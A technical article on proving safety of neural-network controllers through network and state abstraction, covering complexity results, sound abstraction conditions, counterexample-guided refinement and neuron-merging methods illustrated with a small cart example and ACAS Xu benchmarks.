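# Network abstraction and state abstraction in the formal verification of neural-network controllers

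## What must be proved about a neural-network controller, and when an abstraction may stand in for it

A neural-network controller is a neural network that takes the measured state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and returns the next action, such as a braking force. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning or by imitation of an existing controller, but training alone guarantees nothing about how the controller behaves in untested states. Formal verification is the attempt to prove, from the equations of the system and the weights of the network, that no run from a permitted starting state ever enters a forbidden one. Simulation cannot generally prove this because it checks only finitely many runs, and there are usually uncountably many.

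Such a proof is seldom feasible on the exact model, so verifiers use a simpler one. Network abstraction replaces the controller with a smaller or simpler network that has a proven relation to the original. State abstraction replaces the continuous state space with finitely many abstract states, each representing a set of real states. Both are normally over-approximations: the simpler model includes every behaviour of the original and possibly more. Under conditions set out below, the extra behaviour does not invalidate proofs of safety, but it makes a failed proof hard to interpret.

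### The closed loop

Write x for the state, u for the action and N for the network. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and its equations of motion give a function f from the present state and action to the next state. At each step the controller computes u = N(x) and the plant moves to

x⁺ = f(x, N(x)).

The controller and plant together form the closed loop. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) state the verification problem for this model in its simplest form, which is to decide whether the loop can start in some state in a set X₀ of initial states and reach a set of target states after some number of steps. For safety, the target is the set B of unsafe states, and the goal is to prove that the loop cannot reach it.

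Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies ReLU to the total. A neuron is active when that total is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the network computes a piecewise linear function.

A cart small enough to check by hand will serve as the example throughout. It stands x metres from a wall, and its controller has one input and two hidden neurons:

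N(x) = 0.25·ReLU(x) + 0.25·ReLU(x − 1).

The output N(x) is the distance in metres that the cart moves towards the wall in one step, so x⁺ = x − N(x). The cart starts somewhere in [0, 2], and x below 0 is a collision. On [0, 1] the second neuron outputs zero and the next state is 0.75x. On [1, 2] both neurons contribute and the next state is 0.5x + 0.25. Both expressions stay between 0 and 1.25 on their intervals, so every step from [0, 2] ends in [0, 1.25]. The loop is therefore safe, because [0, 1.25] lies inside [0, 2] and the same bound applies to every later step.

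Real plants move continuously, while controllers run at intervals. This is usually modelled as a zero-order hold, in which the controller computes an action every Δ time units and the action stays constant until the next computation. A vehicle may then be clear of an obstacle at two consecutive samples but have driven through it in between. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) therefore defines the reachable states both at a single instant and over a time interval. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation with two operators. One encloses the states at the next sample, and the other encloses the "tube" of states that the plant visits on the way. If the cart rolls at constant speed during each step, its tube is the interval between x and x⁺, and checking the samples is enough.

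A bounded-horizon proof shows that the loop avoids B for the first T steps, while an unbounded one covers every step. The verifier cannot complete an unbounded proof by computing steps one at a time. Kresse and colleagues stop when the enclosure of the states at step k + 1 lies inside the enclosure at step k, because no later step can then reach a state outside the step-k enclosure. The cart meets this test immediately, since [0, 1.25] lies inside [0, 2].

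In temporal logic, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys for robotics, safety is an "always" property, meaning that the state is outside B at every moment. Reaching a goal is an "eventually" property, meaning that the state is in the goal at some moment. Abstraction affects the two differently.

### Why exact analysis is hard

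Much of the early work on verifying networks left out the plant and studied networks in isolation, such as image classifiers (*Neural Network Verification in Control*, 2021). The standard question in that work is whether some input satisfying P makes the network N produce an output satisfying Q. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) writes this open-loop query as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩. By convention Q describes the bad outcome, so "unsatisfiable" establishes the property, and "satisfiable" comes with an input that violates it. For the cart, the query is unsatisfiable if P is 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and Q is x − N(x) < 0, with an extra output neuron to do the subtraction.

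Open-loop queries for ReLU networks are NP-complete when P and Q are conjunctions of linear inequalities. Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017 alongside their solver Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proofs of both NP membership and NP-hardness. The original membership proof guessed an input and ran the network on it, without showing that an input short enough to write down must exist. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece of its activation function each neuron uses. Once every ReLU has a fixed status, the query becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the number of status combinations, which can reach 2^h for h ReLU neurons, so the problem becomes polynomial if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded. The cart on [0, 2] needs two linear programs,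 one on each side of x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange prove hardness by encoding Boolean formulas as networks, and they show that one hidden layer and one output are enough, so verification is hard even for shallow networks. Having few inputs helps somewhat more, which matters for control, where the state is often a handful of positions, speeds and angles. A network with ℓ layers, at most n neurons in each hidden layer and d inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. If d and ℓ are fixed, this bound is polynomial in n, and an algorithm can check the pieces one by one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this enumeration is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, a standard conjecture which implies that satisfiability of Boolean formulas takes exponential time. But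 the exponent can be large. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks, a common benchmark, have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which gives 50^30, or about 10^51. This is an upper bound, not a count for any actual network, but it explains why nobody relies on enumeration.

These results concern worst cases. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines whether random noise in the weights removes the hardness, as it might if the hard networks depended on exact coincidences that training would never produce. In its model, an adversary picks a network, Gaussian noise perturbs every weight and bias, and the verifier's running time is averaged over the noise. No exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP in polynomial time. This holds even for networks with one hidden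 layer and noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹. The proof turns a formula with m clauses into a network whose maximum output is at least m/60 above or below the safety threshold. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but with a smaller constant, so the noise flips the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the theorem leaves room for verifiers that do well on them.

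Verification becomes harder in kind when the controller is connected to the plant it controls, because reachability can then be undecidable. This means that no algorithm answers every reachability question correctly in finite time. The traditional model of a digital controller acting on a physical plant is a hybrid automaton, which has finitely many modes, each with its own law of continuous motion, and rules for switching between them. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, show that reachability is decidable for one restricted class of these automata and undecidable just outside it. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to an automaton whose other variables are ordinary clocks is enough to make reachability undecidable.

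Schilling and Zimmermann show that the network alone can make reachability undecidable. Their plant only copies the action into the state, f(x, u) = u. The network's three inputs hold the line number and the two counters of a two-counter machine, a primitive computer, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. The loop reaches the target exactly when the machine halts, and whether two-counter machines halt is known to be undecidable. Six hidden layers, integer weights and a single initial state suffice. A variant needs only one hidden layer but more inputs.

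The construction needs unbounded counters and a run of unbounded length. With a horizon of T steps and a piecewise-linear plant, the verifier can chain T copies of the network and the plant into one large open-loop query, which is hard but decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann use this kind of unrolling to obtain a semi-decision procedure for a class of plants that includes switched linear systems. The procedure checks one step, then two, then three, and so on, until it finds a violation, and it runs forever if there is none.

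When a network has smooth activations, fixing each neuron's status no longer leaves a linear program. *Verisig* (2018) handles the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, by rewriting the network as a hybrid system and joining it to the plant. It proves that open-loop reachability is decidable for networks with one hidden layer, but for deeper networks only if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is assumed.

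### What makes an abstraction sound

Soundness means that whatever a verifier proves safe on the abstraction is safe on the original model. Let D be the region of the state space where the verifier has built the abstraction. For each state x in D, let A(x) be the set of actions that the abstract controller allows at x. Each abstract state s stands for a set of real states in D. The following conditions are sufficient for soundness.

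- For every x in D, the set A(x) contains the real action N(x).
- The initial abstract states together cover X₀.
- Whenever x belongs to s and u belongs to A(x), the next state f(x, u) belongs to some abstract state s′, and the abstraction has a transition from s to s′.
- An abstract state that contains even one unsafe real state counts as unsafe.
- An abstract state also counts as unsafe if some real state in it, under some allowed action, can pass through B before the next sample.

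The third condition requires every real transition to have an abstract counterpart. Because all abstract states lie in D, the verifier must also show that the loop never leaves the region where the abstraction is valid, a requirement that is easy to overlook. On [0, 2] the cart's controller satisfies 0.25x ≤ N(x) ≤ 0.375x, so the interval between those two lines is a valid abstract controller, simpler than the network. The lines are not valid at x = 3, where the network moves the cart 1.25 metres and the upper line allows only 1.125. An analysis that let the cart reach 3 metres and kept using the lines would not cover the real cart's behaviour. In this example the cart stays within [0, 2], because the lines put the next state between 0.625x and 0.75x, which is at most 1.5.

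In pure network abstraction, every abstract state is a single real state, so the only nontrivial conditions to prove are the containment of N(x) and the restriction to D. In pure state abstraction, A(x) is N(x), and the main task is to find the transitions. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes a common way to do this. For each cell, or region of the divided state space, a network verifier determines which actions the controller can take anywhere in the cell. The verifier must then determine where the plant can go from that cell under those actions. If the set of actions is slightly too large, the abstraction is still sound but coarser.

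We can prove by induction that safety transfers from the abstraction to the real loop. For any real run x₀, x₁, x₂, …, the abstraction has a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … with xₖ in sₖ for every k. This holds at k = 0 because the initial abstract states cover X₀. If it holds at k, then xₖ lies in D, so A(xₖ) contains the action that the network really takes, and the real successor xₖ₊₁ belongs to some abstract state sₖ₊₁ to which sₖ has a transition. The claim therefore holds at k + 1. If xₖ were unsafe for some k, sₖ would be a reachable unsafe abstract state, and the same applies to a collision between samples. So if a search of the abstraction finds no reachable unsafe state, the real loop has no unsafe run. The verifier uses the abstraction to show that the loop stays where the abstraction is valid, but this is not circular, because each step assumes only that the current state lies in D and proves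 the same for the next state.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues made this argument earlier for finite-state programs and hardware in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. They use existential abstraction, in which one abstract state has a transition to another whenever at least one real state in the first has a transition to at least one real state in the second. Their theorem covers safety properties and any other property in their logic that restricts all runs and never asserts that some run exists.

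The induction also works without dividing the state space into pieces. A region is enough to prove safety if it contains X₀, avoids B, and the closed loop never leaves it once inside. Logicians call such a region an inductive invariant, and for the cart [0, 2] is one. An invariant reduces closed-loop safety to an open-loop query. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) first uses a proof about the plant to obtain an invariant and a condition on actions that suffices to preserve it. A network verifier then searches for a state in the invariant where the network's action violates the condition. If it finds none, safety holds after any number of iterations. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, finds that abstraction algorithms produce either small models slowly or large ones quickly, and recommends such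 certificates as a way to avoid the growth in the number of abstract states. The difficulty is then finding a certificate, and given the undecidability results, no method can find one for every safe loop.

### When the check on the abstraction fails

The induction shows that every real run has an abstract counterpart, but not that every abstract run has a real one. If the search reaches an unsafe abstract state, the path to it may therefore be a spurious counterexample, a violation that occurs only in the abstraction.

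This can easily happen with the cart. Over [0, 2] the network's outputs range from 0 to 0.75. An abstract controller that allows any action in [0, 0.75] at every state is sound, because the allowed actions always include N(x). *Neural Network Verification in Control* cites methods that make a similar assumption, letting the controller output its extreme values everywhere. The abstract cart can then be 0.1 metres from the wall and move 0.75 metres forward, while the real cart would move only 0.025 metres from the same position. The abstraction allows this collision because it does not capture the fact that large moves happen only far from the wall, so the collision is not evidence of a fault in the real controller. For the same reason, Kresse and colleagues stress that a controller that fails certification is not necessarily unsafe.

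A run can be spurious even when every step in it is real. A transition from s to s′ needs only one state in s that moves into s′, and the state at which one step arrives need not be the state from which the next departs. For example, suppose the goal is to come within half a metre of the wall, and one cell is [0.5, 1]. The cart at 1 moves to 0.75, which is still in the cell, so the abstraction has a transition from the cell to itself. It therefore has a run that stays in the cell forever, as if the cart jumped back to 1 after every move. The real cart reaches the goal in four steps from the farthest start, x = 2, moving to 1.25, 0.875, 0.656 and then 0.492. Nearer starts take no more steps, so "the cart eventually comes within half a metre" is true, but this abstraction cannot prove it.

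Clarke and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a traffic light. If green and yellow are merged into one abstract state, "go", the abstract light can stay on "go" forever, although the real one always returns to red. This false self-loop does no harm to a safety proof, because it adds no reachable states. But it does add an endless run, and a claim about reaching a goal has to hold on endless runs too. (Goals also reverse the rule for labelling, so an abstract state counts as being in the goal only if all of its real states are.) One remedy is a ranking function, a quantity with a lower bound that must fall at every step, which Abate describes for proofs that programs terminate. While the cart is in [0.5, 1], it advances at least 0.125 metres per step, so it cannot remain there for more than four steps. The verifier must take that fact from the original model, because the graph of cells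 and transitions does not contain it.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates the response to spurious counterexamples. The verifier builds a coarse abstraction and checks the property on it. If the property holds there, it also holds for the original model. If the check gives a counterexample, the verifier tries to reproduce it on the original. If it succeeds, the violation is real. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier refines the abstraction where it was too coarse and checks again. In the version by Clarke and colleagues, the verifier finds the shortest initial segment of the abstract run that no real run can follow and splits the last abstract state in it. Finding the split that adds the fewest abstract states is NP-hard, so they use a fast heuristic. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which their model checker could not handle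 unaided, three rounds of refinement exposed a subtle error.

Whether the loop stops depends on what it is refining. Clarke and colleagues work with finitely many states. Each refinement splits at least one group of states, and a finite set can be split only so many times. They therefore guarantee that the verifier eventually proves the property or finds a real violation, provided the property's counterexamples are simple paths or loops. The verifier must also be able to tell a spurious counterexample from a real one. This takes a single evaluation of the network for an open-loop query, but for a path through cells the verifier must decide whether any real state in the first cell follows the whole path, which can be hard for a nonlinear plant.

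In a continuous state space, the guarantee no longer holds, and refinement may never end. For example, let the cart start in [0.5, 2] and let touching the wall count as unsafe, so that B is everything with x ≤ 0. The cart is safe, since each step leaves it with at least half of its distance to the wall. If the verifier divides [0, 2] into finitely many closed intervals, however, one of them has the form [0, ε]. The cart eventually enters this interval, which counts as unsafe because it contains 0, so the verifier finds a spurious counterexample. It splits the interval, gets another spurious counterexample in [0, ε/2], and never stops. Half-open intervals, with the wall in its own cell, would solve this case. No choice of cells works in every case, because a CEGAR loop that always stopped with the right answer would decide the undecidable problems above.

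Refining the network is better in this respect because it must eventually end. Elboher and colleagues apply CEGAR to open-loop queries by merging neurons and, after each spurious counterexample, splitting some of them again. Since a network has finitely many neurons, refinement can at worst restore the original network. The verifier must then solve the original query after already spending time on every abstraction that failed.

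## Merging neurons so that the smaller network bounds the original from one side

Removing a ReLU neuron can halve the worst-case search, but merging neurons saves time only if the verifier can often stop before it has restored the original network. There is good reason to expect that it can, because a safety property seldom depends on everything the network computes. Suppose that the original network outputs 3 at some input and a smaller network, which never outputs less than the original, outputs 5. This proves that the original's output does not exceed 10 at that input, but not that it does not exceed 4. Many neurons adjust the output only where it is far from the limit, so the verifier does not need to restore them for that query. The method also works with existing solvers unchanged, so it can benefit from any improvement in them.

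Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, used abstraction on neural networks before ReLU became the usual choice, but they simplified the activation function and kept every neuron. Their network had one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from its six joint angles. They covered the sigmoid curve with boxes of width p. The slope never exceeds 1/4, so the curve rises by at most p/4 across a box, and a smaller p gives a tighter enclosure. Whenever the solver returned a spurious counterexample, the tool divided p by the same fixed factor, regardless of what the counterexample was, and tried again.

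Their tool needed one round to prove that the prediction stays within 0.6 metres of the centre and 11 rounds to prove the same for 0.575 metres. For 0.55 metres, it found a real violation after 12 rounds. A coarse model is enough when the limit is far from the network's actual outputs, and the work grows as the limit gets closer to them. This also applies to merging neurons. However, the boxes did not reduce the number of neurons, and Elboher and colleagues note that the approach handled only networks with a few dozen neurons.

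### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

Elboher and colleagues consider queries in which the network has a single output y and the bad outcome is y > c. Other properties can be encoded in this form with a few extra neurons. For example, to ask whether y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃, one adds t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃) and asks whether t₁ + t₂ > 0. They seek a smaller network N̄ with N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every permitted input x, so that if N̄(x) never exceeds c, neither does N(x).

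Merging two arbitrary neurons does not guarantee a one-sided bound. Raising one neuron's value may increase the output along one path and decrease it along another, so neither overestimating nor underestimating that value is safe. Elboher and colleagues therefore first copy neurons, without changing the network's function, until each copy affects the output in only one direction.

The first split separates each hidden neuron's outgoing weights by sign. It replaces the neuron with two copies that both keep its incoming weights. The "pos" copy keeps only the positive outgoing weights, and the "neg" copy keeps only the negative ones.

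The second split works backwards from the output. A neuron is "inc" if increasing its value increases the output, and "dec" if decreasing its value increases the output. The output neuron is inc. Once every neuron in a layer has a label, the procedure splits each neuron in the preceding layer into two copies, one feeding only inc neurons and the other only dec neurons. A pos neuron that feeds inc neurons is inc. So is a neg neuron that feeds dec neurons, because raising it lowers them, which raises the output. The other two combinations are dec.

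This step replaces each original neuron with at most four copies. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so it can grow to as many as 1,200, and merging must then remove more neurons than the step added to make the network smaller than the original.

### The merge, and the sign of the values that enter it

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same hidden layer and have the same two labels. For inc neurons, the merged neuron's incoming weight from each earlier neuron is the larger of the two original weights. For dec neurons, it is the smaller. In both cases, the outgoing weights are the sums of the original ones. Elboher and colleagues assume zero biases to simplify the presentation. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) includes biases, using the larger one for inc neurons and the smaller one for dec neurons.

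Merging two inc neurons cannot lower the network's output if the merged neuron's output m is at least as large as the original outputs a and b. If the original neurons' outgoing weights v and w to a later neuron are positive, then (v + w)m ≥ va + wb, so the later neuron's input rises or stays the same. That neuron is inc, so the network's output cannot fall. If v and w are negative, the later neuron's input falls or stays the same, but that neuron is dec, so the output still cannot fall. The argument for merging dec neurons is symmetrical. Each merge therefore preserves N̄(x) ≥ N(x), and merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

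The argument relies on m ≥ a and m ≥ b, and this step requires the values entering the merged neuron to be non-negative. For example, a network might add the outputs of ReLU(−x) and ReLU(−4x). The larger of the weights −1 and −4 is −1, so the merged network is 2·ReLU(−x). At x = −1, the original outputs 5 but the merged network outputs only 2, so the merged network is not an upper bound and a proof that used it would be invalid.

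The condition that incoming values be non-negative always holds from the second hidden layer on, because those values are outputs of ReLU neurons. It can fail at the first hidden layer, which receives the controller's raw inputs, because these often include speeds and angles that can be negative. Elboher and colleagues mention the condition only in a figure caption, where they justify it by noting that the values come from ReLU neurons. They leave the input neurons unchanged and do not discuss how to merge neurons in a first hidden layer that receives negative inputs. Liu and colleagues also state their result for every input, without the condition.

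The gap is easy to close by leaving the first hidden layer unmerged. Alternatively, if the query gives each input a lower bound l, one can write x = l + x′ with x′ ≥ 0 and move the constant part into the biases. On [−1, 0], the two neurons above become ReLU(1 − x′) and ReLU(4 − 4x′), which merge into ReLU(4 − x′). The merged network then outputs 8 at x = −1, a loose but valid upper bound on the original output of 5. Anyone relying on an implementation should check that it takes one of these precautions or an equivalent one.

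### The cart, with one bound and with two

The cart's controller is N(x) = 0.25·ReLU(x) + 0.25·ReLU(x − 1). Both outgoing weights are positive and lead to the output, so both neurons are pos and inc and they can merge. Their incoming weights are both 1, the larger bias is 0, and the outgoing weights add up to 0.5. This gives

N̄(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x).

Since the cart never moves further than N̄(x), its next position satisfies x⁺ = x − N(x) ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x. If x ≥ 0, then x⁺ ≥ 0 too, so the cart never hits the wall. The proof with the two lines also required checking that the cart stays in [0, 2], where those lines are valid. This proof needs no such check because its bound is valid at every x ≥ 0.

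One bound was enough because the cart could fail in only one direction. Suppose it must also stay within 2 metres of the wall. N̄ limits how far the cart moves forwards, but not how far it moves backwards. For that, the verifier needs a lower bound on N, which it gets by swapping maximum and minimum in the merge rule. The merged neuron then has bias −1, and the lower bound is 0.5·ReLU(x − 1). This is never negative, so the abstract cart never moves backwards, and the two bounds together keep it in [0, 2].

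Most control tasks resemble the second case. A car that brakes too little hits the car in front, but it may be hit from behind if it brakes too hard. In some tasks, such as steering, whether a larger action is more dangerous can depend on the state. A general closed-loop proof therefore needs both an upper and a lower bound for every action. Even with both, the bounds may be too loose to prove the desired property. The cart's lower bound is zero below 1 metre, so the abstract cart may stand still there forever, and the verifier cannot prove that the real cart comes within half a metre of the wall.

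Networks with interval weights provide both bounds at once. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) also uses a two-sided construction, which merges neurons with similar bounds so that the abstract network's output contains the original's. If the plant is piecewise linear and the horizon is fixed, the verifier could in principle instead unroll the loop into one large network with a single output and use the inc and dec labels to track signs through the plant as well. The experiments with one-sided merging described below all concern open-loop queries, so they do not test this approach.

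### Choosing what to merge and what to split

Suppose the cart must never move more than 0.9 metres in one step. Its longest move from [0, 2] is 0.75 metres, at x = 2, but N̄(2) = 1, so x = 2 is a spurious counterexample. Splitting the merged neuron restores the original network, so in this case the abstraction has only added a query.

Larger networks allow many possible merges and splits, and the choice among them affects running time but not soundness. Elboher and colleagues tried two ways to build the first abstraction. "Abstraction to saturation" merges everything it can. The "indicator-guided" version samples permitted inputs and stops merging once the abstract network violates the property at one of them. At each step it merges the pair of neurons whose incoming weights differ least. They expected the indicator-guided version to be faster because it would need fewer refinements, but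 saturation was almost always faster on ACAS Xu. They suggest that very coarse networks are so quick to check that extra rounds of refinement add little time.

Refinement splits off the original neuron that the merge has distorted most at the spurious counterexample. A neuron's score is the largest change in any of its incoming weights, multiplied by the change in its value. For example, three inc neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) merge into a neuron with weights (4, −1). At the input (1, 0), the original neurons output 1, 4 and 2, and the merged one outputs 4. The scores are 3·3 = 9, 0 and 2·2 = 4, so the first neuron leaves the group.

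Each split gives a network N̄′ with N̄(x) ≥ N̄′(x) ≥ N(x). The procedure does all its merging before the first query and only splits afterwards, so it terminates as long as the solver always does.

Liu and colleagues show that the order of merges in adjacent layers can change the abstract network, which Elboher and colleagues treat as determined by which neurons are grouped together. Suppose neuron 1 feeds neuron 3 and neuron 2 feeds neuron 4, both with weight 1, the weights from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 3 are 0, and all four neurons are inc. If the verifier merges 3 and 4 first, both incoming weights become 1, and merging 1 and 2 then adds them to give 2. If it merges 1 and 2 first, the weights to 3 and 4 are both 1, and merging 3 and 4 then takes their maximum, which is 1. Both networks are valid over-approximations, but undoing merges in an arbitrary order may not leave a valid one. Liu and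 colleagues therefore record which steps depend on which, and undo a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

### What the first experiments found

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 networks takes five readings about the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five turning advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Elboher and colleagues combined their method with Marabou, a solver that handles ReLU queries exactly by splitting them into cases, and compared the combination with Marabou alone, with a limit of 20 hours per query.

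The first comparison covered two properties on each of the 45 networks. Marabou solved 58 of the 90 queries with merging and 35 without it. On the queries both versions solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds with merging and 63,671 seconds without.

The second comparison used 900 robustness queries, which check whether a small change to the input can make a different advisory win. Merging solved 805 of them and plain Marabou solved 893, but on the queries that both solved, merging had a median time of only 0.026 seconds, against 15.07 seconds for plain Marabou. Elboher and colleagues had chosen inputs at which the winning advisory scored far better than the runner-up, which favours a coarse model because the network's output is far from the limit. The median time shows how fast merging can be under these conditions, but the 88-query shortfall shows that it can still add more work than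 it saves.

The number of neurons is an imperfect measure of how hard a network is to verify. On the robustness queries, the abstract network that settled the query had 104.4 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the original, counting inputs and outputs. On the 90 property queries the average was 385, so the abstract networks were larger than the originals, yet they were much faster to check. Elboher and colleagues presume that this is because many of the original neurons were still merged. It also helps that copying a neuron adds no combinations of active and inactive neurons that can actually occur, since all copies have the same value before any merging.

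### Reusing the work of a failed attempt

The original method restarts the search from scratch after each refinement. The solver in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) instead records which combinations of active and inactive neurons it has ruled out in the abstract network, and skips the corresponding combinations in the refined one.

Suppose the solver has shown that no violation exists while a merged inc neuron is active, and refinement then splits that neuron into two. The solver can then skip the case where both new neurons are active. If both have positive inputs, the merged neuron would too, since its weights are at least as large and the incoming values are not negative. The abstract network's output is also at least as large as the refined network's, so a violation in this case would also have appeared in the branch already ruled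 out. For dec neurons, the solver can skip the case where both new neurons are inactive if it has ruled out the merged neuron's inactive branch.

This inference is valid only if the solver has made the same case splits in both searches, in the earlier layers and among the other neurons of the same layer. In later layers, it must already have fixed every inc neuron as active and every dec neuron as inactive. These demanding requirements may partly explain why the gain was modest. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, the number of timeouts fell from 125 to 102, and the solver visited 21.5 per cent fewer search-tree states on average. The new version was faster by more than five seconds on 188 queries and slower by more than five seconds on 119. Record-keeping took about 82 of the 885 seconds in an average run. The method also requires changes to the solver's internals, so it can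 no longer be used with any solver unchanged.

### Raising the threshold to match the abstraction

In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) try to avoid spurious counterexamples by changing the property along with the network. If merging raises the output by at least d for every input, the verifier can soundly raise the output limit from c to c + d.

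In Cohen and colleagues' example, the input x lies in [20, 21] and the network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), which is 34x on that interval. Its output is at most 714, below the limit of 800. Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(10x) = 70x, which ranges from 1,400 to 1,470 and so exceeds the limit for every input. To find d, they subtract the original network's largest output from the abstract network's smallest, which gives 1,400 − 714 = 686. Adding d to the limit raises it to 1,486, and the abstract network stays below that.

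Their tool finished 2,674 queries in total on ACAS Xu and on networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, while the earlier merging tool finished 1,618. On ACAS Xu alone, the new tool finished 851 and the earlier tool 397. But on one of the three MNIST networks, the new tool finished fewer queries, 529 against 595. On the ACAS Xu queries that both tools solved, the earlier tool was faster more often, and it needed fewer refinement steps in 73 cases, against 2 for the new tool.

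Cohen and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to the tighter property, but some algebra casts doubt on this. Let u be the upper bound that the tool computes for the original network and l the lower bound for the abstract one. When l is larger than u, the limit rises from c to c + l − u. The abstract network's output is at least l everywhere, so it can stay within the raised limit only if l ≤ c + l − u, which means u ≤ c. But then the bound on the original network already proves the property and no abstract network is needed, as in the example, where 714 is below 800. If u is greater than c, every permitted input still violates the raised limit, so the change removes no spurious counterexample.

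The higher limit, calculated in this way, cannot prove anything that u has not already proved. The experiments fit this reading. With the loosest method of computing bounds, the tool finished 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as without tightening. It finished 851 only with a more precise method. The improvement on ACAS Xu therefore probably comes from better bounds on the original network. The general idea may still be useful if the verifier bounds the difference between the two networks directly, since the algebra above does not rule out a gain from such bounds. In the example, the difference is 70x − 34x = 36x, which is at least 720.

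The older tool's results also vary widely between papers. On 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries with a two-hour limit, it solved 784 in the experiments of Elboher, Cohen and Katz but 397 in those of Cohen and colleagues. Both papers list the same processor model, so the cause is probably a difference in the code or the exact queries. Comparing results within one paper is therefore more reliable than comparing them across papers.

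### Smaller preprocessing and constant neurons

Liu and colleagues reduce the initial growth in network size by showing that the pos and neg labels are unnecessary. One copy of each neuron keeps its positive weights to inc neurons and its negative weights to dec neurons, so raising this copy's value raises the output. The other copy keeps the remaining weights. With only two copies of each neuron, the network at most doubles in size instead of quadrupling.

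A second operation, Freeze, replaces a neuron with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound over the permitted inputs for an inc neuron, and its lower bound for a dec neuron. Its contribution is then added to the biases of the next layer, and the neuron is removed.

The cart example shows why both operations are useful. On [0, 2] its second neuron, ReLU(x − 1), is at most 1. Freezing it at 1 gives the bound 0.25·ReLU(x) + 0.25, which is exact at x = 2 and proves that the cart never moves more than 0.75 metres in a step. Merging could not prove even a 0.9-metre limit. But at x = 0 the frozen controller still moves the cart forward by 0.25 metres, which is a collision, whereas the merged controller stops there because its bound is proportional to the distance from the wall. Freezing also brings back the restriction on the domain, since the constant is valid only for the inputs on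 which the verifier computed it.

NARv, the tool by Liu and colleagues, picks the neuron with the smallest typical value and applies whichever operation it estimates will lose less accuracy. After a spurious counterexample, it undoes steps until that input no longer violates the property. On the ACAS Xu robustness queries, its final networks averaged between 210 and 271 hidden neurons, depending on how large an input change the query allowed, compared with 300 in the originals. Under the same conditions, the final networks from the tool by Elboher and colleagues averaged between 684 and 887, so on average, merging did not offset the initial growth.

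For the smallest input changes, all the tools solved almost every query. For the largest, NARv solved 886 of 900 within an hour, while the older tool solved 327 with its cautious first abstraction and 233 with saturation. This reverses the earlier finding that saturation worked better on ACAS Xu.

NARv also helped Marabou verify image classifiers. On an MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons, Marabou solved 7 of 25 problems alone and 20 with NARv at the largest input change. On a network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it solved none of the 12 problems alone and 7 with NARv at each of the two largest changes. On the easy problems at the smallest MNIST change, both versions solved all 25, but NARv's overhead raised the average time from 60.3 to 99.5 seconds.

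Liu and colleagues obtained similar improvements with Planet, another exact solver that splits cases. They did not test NARv with verifiers that rely mainly on bound propagation, but they suggest running one first to settle the easy queries.

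## Merging neurons into networks with interval weights

One-sided merging, the method of Elboher and colleagues, needs two abstract networks to bound an action from above and below. Interval weights put both bounds into a single network. Every weight and bias becomes a range of numbers, so the network returns a set of possible actions for each state. This set is meant to always contain the real action N(x).

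Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) proposed this construction in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* as a step towards verifying vehicles and other physical systems controlled by neural networks. They analyse only the open-loop problem of enclosing a ReLU network's outputs over a given set of inputs.

### Merging a layer

Choosing one number from each interval in an interval neural network gives an ordinary network, and the output set contains the outputs of all networks obtained this way. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal build an interval network by dividing each hidden layer into groups and replacing each group with one neuron. They do not merge input or output neurons. The merged neuron's bias is the interval hull of the group's biases, which is the smallest interval containing them. The weight from one merged neuron to another is the hull of all the weights between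 the two groups, multiplied by the number of neurons in the source group.

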